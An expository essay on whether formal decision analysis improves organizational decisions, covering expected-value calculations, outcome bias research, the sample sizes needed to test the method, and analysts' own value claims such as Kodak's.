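# Does formal decision analysis improve decisions in organizations?

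## What formal decision analysis is and how organizations use it

Decision analysis is a structured method for making difficult choices. Its users list the options, the uncertain events that could affect each one and the decision maker's aims, put numbers on the uncertainties and aims, and calculate how the options compare. Oil companies adopted it around 1960 to decide where to drill. Pharmaceutical companies use it to choose among research projects, other firms use it for new products and factories, and governments apply a closely related method to proposed regulations. Most large decisions in an organization meet the conditions that Keeney, in *Decision Analysis*, gives for the method to be useful: an objective, several options of which only one can be chosen, consequences that differ between options and are not all equally valued, and usually some uncertainty about what those consequences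 will be.

Decision analysis is mainly prescriptive. As Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004) use the term in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, this means that analysts help real people decide by applying a theory of how a perfectly consistent person would choose, while allowing for the known weaknesses of human judgment. Whether this method helps people is an empirical question, even though the theory of rational choice behind it can be justified by logic alone.

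### The steps of an analysis

An analyst first frames the decision by establishing what it is, who will make it, and what can wait. The analyst then lists the options, a step that deserves more time than it usually gets because the calculation can only compare options that someone has thought of. Next, the analyst collects a value for each possible outcome, usually in money, and probabilities for the uncertain events, from records where they exist and otherwise from the people who know most. Finally, the analyst combines the probabilities and values into a figure for each option, changes the doubtful inputs to see whether the ranking holds (sensitivity analysis), and makes a recommendation.

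In practice, people go through these steps more than once. In their textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, the consultants McNamee and Celona (2008) advise starting with a crude model, using sensitivity analysis to find which inputs matter, and adding detail only to those. They also warn against confusing decision analysis with its best-known diagram, the decision tree. They report that many analyses never reach the tree stage because defining the problem properly turns out to be most of the work.

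In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips describes a case from around 1980 that shows the whole sequence. A British manufacturer earned 70 percent of its revenue from one product, which had nearly killed a user. The managing director wanted a safer design and feared a government ban, but for 11 months the board had rejected every proposal for change. Phillips framed the choice as changing the design or keeping it. The uncertainties included the arrival of a rival technology, when the company's own new technology would be ready, and the sales of a redesigned product. The managing director got his team to agree on probabilities, and the finished decision tree had about 50 paths, not counting the branches for profit. The new design came out ahead. When board members disputed figures, new ones were entered into the computer during the meeting, and the results showed that the old design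 would win only if three separate changes all held at once. No member believed all three, and the board approved the new design that day.

The analysis almost certainly changed the decision there, which many analysts cannot show about their own work. The analyst's own account of the case does not show whether the company was better off as a result.

### A drilling decision worked through

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a smaller problem. Suppose that a company can drill a well for £10m. Its geologists see a 20 percent chance of a find worth £80m and an 80 percent chance of a dry hole. A find therefore brings a net gain of £70m, and a dry hole a loss of £10m. The expected monetary value (EMV) of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

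EMV of drilling = 0.2 × £70m − 0.8 × £10m = £14m − £8m = £6m

Drilling has a higher expected monetary value (EMV) than walking away, which has an EMV of zero, so on this criterion the company should drill. A decision tree shows the choice between drilling and walking away as a square with two branches, and the uncertainty about oil as a circle with two branches. The analyst works backwards from the payoffs at the tips of the branches.

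The next step is to test how sensitive the EMV is to the chance of a find, *p*. The EMV is £80m × *p* − £10m, which is zero when *p* is 12.5 percent. Two geologists who disagree over whether the chance is 15 or 25 percent don't need to settle it for this decision, because the EMV is positive either way. But a colleague's estimate of 10 percent would make the EMV negative, so the reasons for it are worth hearing.

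The company might also pay to learn more before it drills. Suppose a survey could show for certain whether the oil is there. The company would then drill only if the survey found oil, so its EMV before seeing the result would be 0.2 × £70m + 0.8 × £0 = £14m. That is £8m more than the EMV without the survey, so perfect information is worth at most £8m. A real survey is worth less because it can be wrong. Analysts call the increase in EMV the value of information. It is one of the more useful things the method offers because it shows the most an organization should spend on further study.

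An imperfect survey can cost more than it is worth. Macmillan (2000), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Investment Decision-Making in the Upstream Oil and Gas Industry*, works through an older textbook example in which a well costs $100,000, has a 55 percent chance of striking oil and earns $400,000 if it does. Drilling at once has an expected monetary value (EMV) of $120,000. A $30,000 seismic test has a 60 percent chance of a favourable result, which would raise the chance of oil to 85 percent. An unfavourable result would lower it to 10 percent, and the company would not drill. With the test, the EMV falls to $114,000, because the information is worth $24,000 but costs $30,000.

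Macmillan then shows that a cautious executive should still buy the test. EMV treats a pound lost and a pound gained as equally important, which suits a large company with many wells. But a company with money for only three wells like the £10m one has a 51 percent chance of finding nothing in any of them, and it could go bankrupt despite the £6m average. Analysts can allow for this by replacing the money values with utilities, numbers that express how much each outcome matters to the decision-maker, and calculating the expected utility. In Macmillan's example, this changes the recommendation to buying the test, which serves as a kind of insurance.

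### Where the numbers come from

Calculating a figure like the £80m in the drilling example takes a good deal of work. According to Macmillan, about seven years passed in the North Sea between the first exploration spending and the commitment to develop a field, and oil came three or four years after that. Money that far off is worth less than money now. The standard correction is discounted cash flow, in which the analyst divides each year's expected cash flow by (1 + *r*) once for each year until it arrives, where *r* is the discount rate. The net present value (NPV) is the sum of the results, less the initial investment. Macmillan gives the example of a project that costs $5,000 today and returns $2,000 a year for five years. Its NPV is $2,582 at a discount rate of 10 percent, but only $982 at 20 percent. Some oil companies raise the rate as a rough allowance for risk, but many theorists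 dislike this because it does not distinguish safe projects from risky ones.

An NPV of this kind still uses a single guess for each input, whereas Monte Carlo simulation uses a range. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates the NPV, and repeats this thousands of times, which gives a probability distribution of NPVs. For a hypothetical oil field of 150 million barrels, Macmillan reports an NPV of $125m with every input at its most likely value. Ten thousand random trials gave an average NPV of $124m, but the results ranged from a loss of $112m to a gain of $422m.

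Percentiles summarize such a distribution. The outcome has a 10 percent chance of being at or below the P10 and an even chance of being at or below the P50. Some oil companies number percentiles in reverse, so their P10 is the high value. For Macmillan's field the P10 was $27m, the P50 $122m and the P90 $223m, and 4 or 5 percent of the trials lost money. The company would probably develop the field with or without the simulation. Macmillan observes that seeing the range of possible outcomes gives the decision-makers greater comfort, which is a real benefit but a different one from a better decision.

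A simulation can also mislead if the ranges fed into it are wrong. Experts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events they give an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In his memoir *Decision Analysis* (2002), Raiffa, one of the field's founders, recalls collecting judgments from experts, many of them design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it only a third of the time. A simulation that uses ranges like those will produce a distribution that is too narrow, and its P10 will look precise but understate the danger. Hubbard and Samuelson, in INFORMS's *Analysis Placebos* (2009), cite several studies in which training improved experts' calibration, but add that very few modelers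 use such training.

Reference class forecasting bases a prediction on the distribution of results from similar past projects, so the prediction doesn't depend on how confident the experts are. Suppose planners expect a new road to cost £100m. If half of comparable roads cost at least 20 percent more than their first estimates, and a fifth cost at least 50 percent more, then the new road's P50 is £120m and its P80 is £150m. The extra £20m or £50m in the budget is called contingency. The hard part is deciding which past projects count as similar.

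### Origins

Decision analysis grew out of a disagreement among statisticians about what probability means. Most statisticians of the 1950s applied probability only to long-run frequencies, but a manager launching a new product has no series of identical launches from which to calculate one. A minority held that a probability can express one person's degree of belief, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave that view an axiomatic foundation. Raiffa, then at Columbia University, had already adopted it but kept quiet because his colleagues objected so strongly. In 1957 he received an offer from Harvard, where he met Robert Schlaifer, a classicist with one semester of calculus whom the Business School had assigned to teach statistics. Schlaifer had read the standard works and concluded on his own that their approach was wrong for business purposes. Together they wrote *Applied Statistical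 Decision Theory* (1961). Raiffa began drawing problems as trees because many of the business students were bright but knew little mathematics.

The first industrial test was in oil drilling. Jack Grayson, a doctoral student of Raiffa's, wanted to describe how independent oil drillers made decisions, and Raiffa persuaded him to work out how they ought to make them, including how they should share risks among partners. Macmillan identifies Grayson's 1960 study as the first use of simulation on exploration investments, and Raiffa says it convinced him that the statistical framework was too restrictive for managers' problems.

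*Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson et al., 2026) reports that a participant in a seminar at General Electric asked Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard replied that of course it could, then spent the night working out how. He published the term "decision analysis" in 1966. Raiffa had independently been teaching a course under the same name since 1964. Also in 1966, the Stanford Research Institute set up a consulting group under James Matheson, with Howard as its leading academic. The group advised on whether the US government should seed hurricanes to weaken them, and Xerox became a major client.

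From there the method spread through consultants and former students. Macmillan mentions applications to pollution controls at a coal-fired power plant and to the US Postal Service's nine-digit zip code. The *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, by Parnell, Bresnick and colleagues, opens with success stories from the oil company Chevron and the pharmaceutical industry.

Governments adopted a somewhat different approach. CNA's *What Would You Say You Do Here* (2026), a guide to neighbouring disciplines, identifies decision analysis by its use of the decision-maker's own values, uncertainties and tolerance for risk. Policy analysis, by contrast, compares alternatives to advise on public decisions, which no single person's preferences can decide. Regulatory impact analysis has features of both. In it, a government assesses the problem behind a proposed rule, the alternatives to the rule, and its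 costs and benefits.

### Forecasts, formulas and discussion

Evidence about decision analysis is easy to confuse with evidence about related practices such as forecasting. A forecaster who estimates a 20 percent chance of oil supplies one input to the decision. A better forecast helps only if it could change the choice, and the company in the example would still drill if the estimate fell from 20 to 15 percent. Accurate forecasts alone therefore don't show that anyone made better decisions.

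A statistical decision rule is a formula fitted to past cases and applied to each new one, as when a bank lends to every applicant above a certain score. Hubbard and Samuelson cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that regression models built on historical data consistently beat expert intuition across a wide range of subjects. This is good evidence for formulas where decisions repeat and records exist, but it is much less relevant to a decision tree that an analyst builds once, for one factory, from its managers' judgments.

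Decision analysis usually replaces informal deliberation through meetings and memos, but the two overlap. Phillips describes "decision conferences", at which a facilitator builds the model in front of the people responsible for the problem. At an early one, the head of Westinghouse's elevator division and about 20 managers worked together for three days. If a company chooses well after such a conference, the reason may be the calculations or the three days of uninterrupted talk among people who seldom meet. A fair test of the method would have to separate the effects of the two.

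### Clemen's complaint

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, complained in a 1999 paper that after four decades of developing tools, studying the psychology of decisions and applying the tools to real problems, no researcher had shown conclusively what works and what does not. This summary of his complaint comes from Macmillan, who wrote a thesis to try to answer him. Clemen thought the lack of evidence was one reason why organizations used the methods so little. He also thought people in the field avoided the question because they had a stake in the answer. "Asking whether decision analysis works is risky", he wrote, since consultants, academics and instructors could lose clients or even their jobs.

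Clemen held the same view nine years later, in a chapter for Kugler, Smith and colleagues' *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments* (2008). He distinguished two standards of success. A method is weakly effective if it leads to choices that informed judges prefer before the outcomes are known. It is strongly effective if the people who use it get more of what they want over the long run, which matters because a good decision can have a bad outcome. He found relatively little work on weak effectiveness and "virtually no research" comparing decision analysis with other methods on strong effectiveness.

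Hubbard and Samuelson, who took up the complaint the following year, compared a method that merely satisfies its users to brandy for a freezing mountaineer, who feels warmer while losing heat faster. Phillips describes one satisfied user, Robb Wilmot, then head of the British computer maker ICL, who had £200m to divide among alternatives to mainframe computers. Wilmot tried one assumption after another in the model, said he now knew what to do, and told Phillips how great it was to try out the future before having to live it. Phillips presents this as the method working as it should. He adds that he still does not know what Wilmot decided, so by Clemen's stricter standard the case is not evidence for or against the method.

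## Why good results do not prove good decisions

Even if Phillips had later learned how Wilmot divided the £200m, and that ICL had prospered, this would be weak evidence for the model, because managers can choose badly and be lucky. Analysts therefore distinguish decision quality, which is how good a decision was given what people could know when they made it, from outcome quality, which is how well things turned out.

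Drilling the £10m well with a 20 percent chance of an £80m find is a sound decision for a company that can afford the loss, because the expected monetary value (EMV) is £6m. Yet the company has a four in five chance of drilling a dry hole. Suppose a rival spends £10m on a well where its own geologists see only a 5 percent chance of the same find. That decision is reckless, because the EMV is 0.05 × £80m − £10m, a loss of £6m. But the rival still has a one in twenty chance of striking oil and making £70m.

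An outsider who sees only the result can still learn something from it. Suppose she initially thinks a company is equally likely to be the sound one or the reckless one. A find is four times as likely after the sound decision, so it should raise her confidence that the decision was sound from 50 to 80 percent. A dry hole should lower it only to 46 percent. Most wells come up dry after either decision, so she usually learns very little.

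### What makes a decision good

McNamee and Celona define a decision as a commitment of resources that the decision-maker can't undo without some loss. They call it good if it follows logically from the decision-maker's options, information and values. *Would You Know a Good Decision if You Saw One?*, an article by Reidar Bratvold and Steve Begg for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, gives nearly the same definition.

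Many consultants use a longer checklist, also called decision quality. According to Matheson and his co-authors, it owes much to Myron Tribus, a client at Xerox who had adopted W. Edwards Deming's "total quality management" and challenged the analysts to examine their own practice. McNamee and Celona's version has six items: an appropriate frame, creative options that the organization could carry out, reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, correct reasoning, and commitment to action. The list includes commitment because managers in a large organization can agree on the best option and then fail to act on it.

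The short definition and the checklist can lead to different judgments of the same decision. A manager who believes, on no evidence, that a well has a 60 percent chance of success reasons consistently when he drills it. McNamee and Celona would allow a colleague to reject his information and still call the decision good, but it fails the checklist because it lacks reliable information. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a National Academies guide for transport officials, applies the stricter standard that the decision-maker's beliefs should reflect how the world works.

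An organization can apply either standard before any results come in. McNamee and Celona advise recording the main inputs when the decision is made. Critics can then put their own probabilities into the model, see whether the recommendation changes, and calculate how much value the company would lose by choosing wrongly. The company files the answer as a kind of minority report. For a later reviewer, this record is better evidence than the memories of people who by then know the result.

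### Outcome bias

Reviewers who know how a decision turned out find it hard to ignore the result. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments for *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They told participants everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so the outcome should not have affected how participants judged the decision.

In one experiment by Baron and Hershey, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with heart pain. His doctor chose a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged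 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no, but those seven had still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

Perhaps the students suspected that the doctors knew more than was in the description. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to rate decisions in a set of money gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated his choice of the safe $200 lower if they learned that the gamble would have won, at 9.3 instead of 15.1.

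The bias can even lead people to rank a worse decision above a better one. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them. Each would get $20 for every red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew red from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red deck. That was the poorer choice, because a red card is evidence that the unknown deck holds more reds. The switch happened to win, and 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the classmate choose again, while one became less willing. In another version, the classmate drew black from the unknown deck and switched, which was sensible, but the switch happened to lose. Three participants became more willing to let the classmate choose again, and 12 became less willing.

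It is less clear why people judge decisions by their outcomes. A death during surgery may draw attention to the arguments against operating. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking 41 people to rate the importance of each argument. The ratings shifted with the outcome as expected when doctors chose surgery, but not when patients did. In a further experiment with 29 people, outcomes also affected predictions of a doctor's future competence, even among participants who thought outcomes were irrelevant to it. That shift was small, about 3 points out of 100.

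These were small samples of students, but the main result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings averaged 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was larger than in 1988, at 1.10 standard deviations when the doctor had decided and 0.77 when the patient had, but the change of design makes the two studies hard to compare. Only 44 of the 705 people who finished the survey thought they should disregard the outcome, and those 44 still showed the bias. Most participants were applying a standard they believed in, so "bias" may be the wrong word. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, argued against Hershey and Baron that researchers can study such judgments without first settling whether they are errors.

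Studies often compare executives' ratings of their past decisions with profits. This is weak evidence because the ratings already partly reflect the profits. The two would be correlated even if the quality of the decisions had made no difference.

### The argument for judging only the process

Many decision analysts conclude that a reviewer should ignore results altogether. The National Academies guide quotes two business scholars who call outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality". Written out, the argument runs like this:

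1. People can choose only on the basis of what they know, or could find out in time.
2. What happens next depends partly on events that they could neither foresee nor control.
3. A verdict on a decision should depend only on what the decision-maker could know or control.
4. A reviewer can find out what the decision-maker knew, wanted and was able to do.
5. So the reviewer should judge the decision on those facts and leave the result out.

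McNamee and Celona argue that a decision made with limited knowledge can still be a good one, which some people dispute. They point out that waiting for more information costs money and gives competitors time, and that some uncertainties resolve only when the result arrives. They concede that a bad result usually does point to a bad decision in routine operations, where there is little uncertainty. Their argument is about strategic choices, such as whether to build a factory.

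The argument for ignoring luck when judging a decision rests on the purpose of judging it. A company that punishes managers for bad luck teaches them to avoid risk, including risks worth taking, though McNamee and Celona note that managers will still take risks whose results lie in the distant future. A single result also does little to improve the next choice, because nobody will know that choice's result in advance. Baron and Hershey say that an outcome by itself can improve a decision only for someone who is clairvoyant.

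The argument for ignoring results is weakest where it assumes that a reviewer can find out what the decision-maker knew. The experiments gave participants all the facts, but a board of directors gets its information from the managers it is reviewing, who have a strong incentive to present their reasoning well. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the decision-maker holds private information, especially when he has a motive to mislead. A board that never looked at results would have to judge managers by their own accounts of their decisions.

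### The objection that nothing could prove the method wrong

Analysts face a harder problem when they apply the same argument to their own method. If a good decision means one that followed the process, then everyone who follows the process decides well by definition, and no run of failures could count as evidence against the method. SDG, a consulting firm that Howard and Matheson helped to found in 1981, comes close to this position in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*. The article tells clients that if they have followed the process correctly, they can state with confidence that they made the best possible choice. It treats the view that one must wait for results to judge a decision as a confusion.

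Fischhoff raised this worry in *Clinical Decision Analysis* (1980), which compared decision analysis with psychotherapy. Both had grown quickly because of a coherent theory and stories of clients who felt helped. Psychotherapists then faced a series of crises as they tried to turn their art into a clinical science, which meant testing whether their treatments worked. *An Assessment of Decision Analysis* lists doubt about how much decision analysis improves actual decisions among the main criticisms of the field.

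Hubbard and Samuelson answer the objection in their INFORMS article. They accept that a good decision can turn out badly, but only "at the level of an individual decision". If someone offers even money on the roll of a die, betting on "not 6" is rational but can lose. Over 20 rolls, however, always betting on "not 6" wins about 17 times on average, compared with about three times for always betting on 6. A better process must eventually produce better results on average, or the claim that it is better has no content.

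I think this reply succeeds, and it also limits what the process argument can establish.

It is right to ignore luck when judging one manager's decision on full information, but a method guides many decisions, and luck tends to cancel out across them. Results are also the only check on whether information is reliable, which is one of the items on the checklist. If wells that geologists rate at 20 percent strike oil 5 percent of the time, the geologists' probabilities are badly calibrated, however carefully the company followed the process.

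### How many decisions a fair test needs

Averaging looks easy in the die example because the gap between the two bets is huge. Suppose instead that a researcher compares the average returns of *n* decisions that managers made with a method and *n* that they made without it. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of returns across decisions, and *δ* the true improvement from the method. Chance alone will typically move the difference between the two averages by *σ*√(2/*n*), the standard error of that difference.

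The researcher wants protection against two mistakes. If the method does nothing, she should wrongly report a difference only 5 percent of the time, so she counts a difference only if it exceeds *z*₁ = 1.96 standard errors. If the method works, she wants an 80 percent chance of detecting it (80 percent power), so the true improvement must lie a further *z*₂ = 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Setting *δ* equal to (*z*₁ + *z*₂) standard errors and solving for *n* gives the number of decisions needed in each group:

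n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²(σ/δ)²

Suppose the method raises the average return by 5 percentage points, a gain most companies would welcome, and individual returns have a standard deviation of 50 points. Then *σ*/*δ* is 10, and the researcher needs about 1,570 decisions per group. A company that made 20 such decisions a year, half with the method and half without, would take 157 years to collect that many.

Counting successes instead of measuring returns helps only a little. For a success rate *p*, the variance *σ*² is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 at 20 percent and 0.1875 at 25 percent. Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent takes about 1,090 decisions per group, using the average of the two variances in the formula. For wells like the £10m one, whose returns have a standard deviation of £32m, detecting an improvement of £2m a well would take about 4,000 wells per group.

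The National Academies guide uses poker to argue for judging decisions by process. In its example, experienced players make the choice most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51 percent, because they will come out ahead over many plays. At even money, a player would need about 19,600 hands to distinguish a 51 percent success rate from 50 percent by the same standard. Poker players can play that many hands, but companies make far too few large decisions, such as whether to build a factory, to detect so small an advantage from their results.

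Small studies can miss a real improvement or exaggerate it. With 50 decisions per group and the same spread of returns, the standard error is 10 points, so a researcher could reliably detect only an improvement of at least 28 points. She could miss a valuable 5-point gain, and any statistically significant gain she did find would be at least 19.6 points, about four times the true one. Experiments that give many people the same decision can need far fewer cases, but company records rarely contain such comparisons.

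### Obstacles in company records

Even a very large sample of company records would leave other problems, the most basic being that rejected options have no results to record. As McNamee and Celona point out, there is usually no way to see what would have happened under the alternative, so nobody can tell from the outcome whether the company chose the better option. The missing comparison is called the counterfactual, which here means what people would have decided, or what would have happened, without the analysis.

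The gap between good results and good decisions matters most when the method works by stopping bad projects. An analyst who persuades a company not to drill ten wells like the rival's saves it £60m on average, but the saving doesn't appear in its accounts. The projects that went ahead do appear, and they tend to return less than forecast even when the choice was right, because managers favour options whose value has been overestimated (the optimizer's curse).

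The results of a decision can also take years to appear. A North Sea oil field took about ten years to go from first exploration spending to first oil. By then the price of oil had changed, the managers who made the decision had often moved on, and others had carried it out well or badly. A researcher who wants quick results has to study decisions that play out quickly, which may be the ones where formal analysis matters least.

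Hard decisions also attract more analysis. This causes confounding, in which a third factor, here difficulty, creates a misleading correlation between using analysis and succeeding or failing. Suppose easy decisions succeed 60 percent of the time and hard ones 30 percent, and that analysis adds 5 percentage points to both. If four-fifths of the analysed decisions are hard but only one-fifth of the others are, the analysed decisions succeed 41 percent of the time and the rest 54 percent. Analysis appears to do harm even though it raises the success rate for both easy and hard decisions. Confounding can also make analysis look better than it is, because rich and well-managed companies, which are likely to do better anyway, can more easily afford analysts. Collecting more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

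Finally, a few large payoffs can dominate the average. Suppose that 1 percent of projects succeed and pay enough to cover the losses on all the others, and that a better method raises the success rate to 1.25 percent. That is the same proportional gain as a rise from 20 to 25 percent, but detecting it takes about 28,000 projects per group instead of 1,090. A company that runs 100 such projects at the old rate has a 37 percent chance of having no successes, so its average return is almost no evidence of how well it chooses projects.

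### Five links between a method and its benefit

Since a direct test of results is so demanding, most researchers measure something closer to the analysis itself. Their evidence is easier to compare if one separates the steps by which a method could benefit an organization:

1. People use the method.
2. Its forecasts are accurate.
3. Its output changes the choice.
4. The new choice is better in expectation.
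5. Results improve.

*How Effective Are Decision Analyses?* (Schilling, Oeser and Schaub, 2007) divides effectiveness into only three parts, which are the effectiveness of the process, of its output and of the outcome. The five-part version separates accurate forecasts from changed choices, which people often confuse.

Whether a company uses decision analysis is the easiest thing to measure, through surveys, but also the least informative. Bratvold and Begg complain in their SPE article that some companies treat decision analysis as boxes to tick before approving a project, which gives only an illusion of diligence. Forecast accuracy is a better test, and a researcher can check it against records without knowing what the company would otherwise have done. But a more accurate forecast may leave the choice unchanged, as in the drilling example. A rough forecast can also be good enough, since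 the company only needs to know which option is best.

To show that the analysis changed the choice, an evaluator has to establish what the managers would have done without it, ideally by asking them beforehand. The case of the British manufacturer is unusually clear because its board had refused a safer design for 11 months. It is harder to show that the new choice was better in expectation. The analyst's own model cannot show this, because the recommended option is always the one that scores best in that model. Independent experts can judge the choice before anyone knows the outcome, and in a laboratory the experimenter may know the right answer.

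Better choices should improve results on average, but poor execution can waste the gain, and the analysis itself costs money. The average gain is also smaller because companies don't use the method for every decision, and the analysis doesn't always change the choice. Suppose a company uses the method for half its decisions, the analysis changes one in five of those, and each changed choice is worth £5m more in expectation. The average gain over all the company's decisions is £0.5m, a tenth of the gain from a changed choice. The required sample grows with the square of *σ*/*δ*, the standard deviation of results divided by the average gain. A researcher who compares all the decisions of companies with and without the method therefore needs a hundred times as many as one who could pick out the choices that the analysis changed.

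## Estimates of value by the analysts themselves

An analyst who works inside a company can often say which choices an analysis changed, which an outside researcher seldom can. Some analysts have gone on to put a price on those changes. The usual calculation compares the option that the company chose with the one it would otherwise have taken:

value added = expected value of the chosen option − expected value of the option the company would have taken without the analysis

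Both terms normally come from the analyst's own model. In the earlier example, if managers were about to reject the £10m well and an analysis persuaded them to drill, the analysis added £6m. If they would have drilled anyway, it added nothing, and the company still had to pay for it.

### A billion dollars at Eastman Kodak

Two years after Clemen complained that no researcher had shown what works, Clemen and Kwit (2001) tried to value the method's contribution to a whole company in *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*. They went through ten years of project records, assigned a value to the projects whose files held usable figures, and extrapolated from those to the rest. They estimated that decision analysis had contributed around a billion dollars.

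A decade of records is much better evidence than one success story, because nobody can pick out the best case. Clemen and Kwit were partly insiders, though, since they list their employers as Duke University and Kodak. They also concede that most decision analyses are one-off projects, which makes it hard for an organization to identify and document their value.

The estimated total in a study like this depends heavily on the extrapolation. In a hypothetical archive of 200 projects, 40 have usable figures, with an average gain of £5m. If the other 160 gained as much on average, the total is £1bn. But analysts may keep fuller files on their most successful projects. If the other 160 gained an average of only £1m, the total is £360m.

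Clemen himself did not treat the Kodak figure as settling the matter, and he repeated his complaint in 2008.

### What other companies and their advisers claim

Krumm and Rolle (1992), who both worked for the chemical company Du Pont, give a smaller figure with less supporting evidence. *Management and Application of Decision and Risk Analysis in Du Pont* reports that one of the company's businesses used the method to develop a strategy that "enhances value by $175 million". The abstract does not name the strategy it replaced. Krumm and Rolle describe the method as a way to select the strategies with the greatest expected shareholder value, so the $175 million is probably the difference between two forecasts. The drug company SmithKline Beecham reported a similar kind of gain.

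The available measures for General Motors show how much the company used the method, which is the weakest of the five links. Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) describes the company's "dialogue decision process", in which a project team frames a problem and compares several options. The company applied the process to more key projects every year, and by 2004 its support unit had 25 core professionals. This growth may not have been smooth. *Perspective on Decision Analysis Applications* (Keefer, Kirkwood and Corner, 2007) lists a 2002 conference talk titled "Marketing of DA at GM: Rise and fall".

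Chevron's program was far larger. The company had trained more than 25,000 employees when it won an award from the Society of Decision Professionals, according to INFORMS's *Lumina, Chevron earn DA honors* (2015). The society said that the program had helped Chevron beat its peers on total shareholder return over both five and ten years. This claim has the advantage of comparing Chevron with real companies rather than with modeled results. But shareholder returns also depend on the oil price and on which fields a company already owns, and the society did not say how much of the difference came from better decisions.

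INFORMS's *Operations research at Chevron* (2018) attributes a much larger value, roughly $10 billion, to Petro, a refinery optimization tool that uses a different method from decision analysis.

Most published accounts of these programs come from people with a stake in them. Neal and Putt, senior members of Chevron's decision analysis team, described the company's twenty years of experience in *Implementation of Decision Analysis* (2010). After he retired, Neal wrote an article about the program for the *Harvard Business Review* with Carl Spetzler, chief executive of Strategic Decisions Group (SDG). Spetzler's chapter *Building Decision Competency in Organizations* (2007) reports a "significant positive impact" on organizations that master the method and describes two large corporations that did so. These people know the programs best, but they would find it awkward to report that the programs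 had no benefit.

### Who names the baseline

Skaf, in *Portfolio Management in an Upstream Oil and Gas Organization*, claims no monetary value for his award-winning project. There is a case for this, because such an estimate requires subtracting the value of what would have happened without the analysis, and a small change in assumptions can change that value completely.

One of SDG's own cases shows the difficulty. A company had spent thirty years developing a way to extract bitumen, a heavy oil, from deep oil sands. Its engineers wanted to build a demonstration project with a refinery on a remote site, but senior managers repeatedly turned them down. With the lease running out, the engineers and managers went through the dialogue decision process. The analysis showed that the company would do best to extract the bitumen and pay others to refine it, and the managers quickly agreed.

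SDG gives no figures, so suppose that extraction alone was worth $300m and extraction with a refinery was worth $100m. An analyst who takes the engineers' plan as the baseline reports a gain of $200m. But the managers had rejected that plan. If they would otherwise have let the lease lapse, the gain was $300m, but if someone would have suggested outsourcing the refining at the next meeting, it was close to nothing. The analyst can't tell from the model what would have happened, and usually has to rely on what people remember or guess.

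Consultants' claims about how much value companies waste use a still more demanding baseline. SDG says that companies in some cases waste half to three-quarters of a decision's potential value. It also describes a team that nearly withheld a "crazy" strategy, which turned out in the analysis to have four times the potential value of any other on the list. By this reckoning, the company would have wasted three-quarters of the value if it had chosen the next best strategy. That figure is right only if the analysts' estimate for the boldest and least familiar option was about right.

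A default written into law is a firmer baseline because nobody has to guess what the rules would otherwise have required. In California, the original leases required oil companies to remove their offshore platforms completely. A team that included Max Henrion of Lumina Decision Systems compared this with cutting the structures off 85 feet below the surface and leaving the rest as a reef, and found that partial removal would cost up to $500m less. However, lawmakers might have changed the rules without the team's analysis.

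### Whether the company acted, and whether anyone checked

SDG calls the hand-off from the people who decide to the people who implement a frequent source of failure and lost value. If a new plan is worth £20m more than the old one, but companies carry out only 60 percent of such plans, the expected gain is £12m. At that rate, an analyst who adds up recommendations at their full value will overstate the total by two-thirds. In 2010, California legislators passed the law that permitted partial removal, but the saving arises only when an owner converts a platform.

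A later audit can check the forecast for the chosen option but not for the rejected one, which has no results. But if chosen projects earn £8m less than forecast on average, the reported gains are probably too high, unless the analysts overestimated the rejected options by as much, and there is good reason to expect that they did not.

### The optimizer's curse

The reported gain will be too large even if the analyst names the right baseline, the company carries out every choice, and the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average. An option can have the highest estimate because it is the best or because its estimate is too high, so choosing the highest estimate favours overestimated options as well as good ones. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

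The proof is short. Write *V* for an option's estimated value and *μ* for its true value. Let *c* be the option with the highest estimate, which the company chooses, and *b* the option that is truly best. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than *b*, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than *c*. The last expression is the error in the estimate for *b*, which averages zero. So the first expression, the company's disappointment with its choice, averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors can make the company choose something other than *b*.

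The effect can be large. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of five options that are all worth the same, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of £10m. The highest of five such errors averages 1.163 standard deviations, so the option with the highest estimate will look £11.6m better than it is, on average. If the company would otherwise have taken a particular one of the five, the estimate for that option is correct on average, because nobody selected it for its high estimate. The analyst will therefore report an average gain of £11.6m when the real gain is nil.

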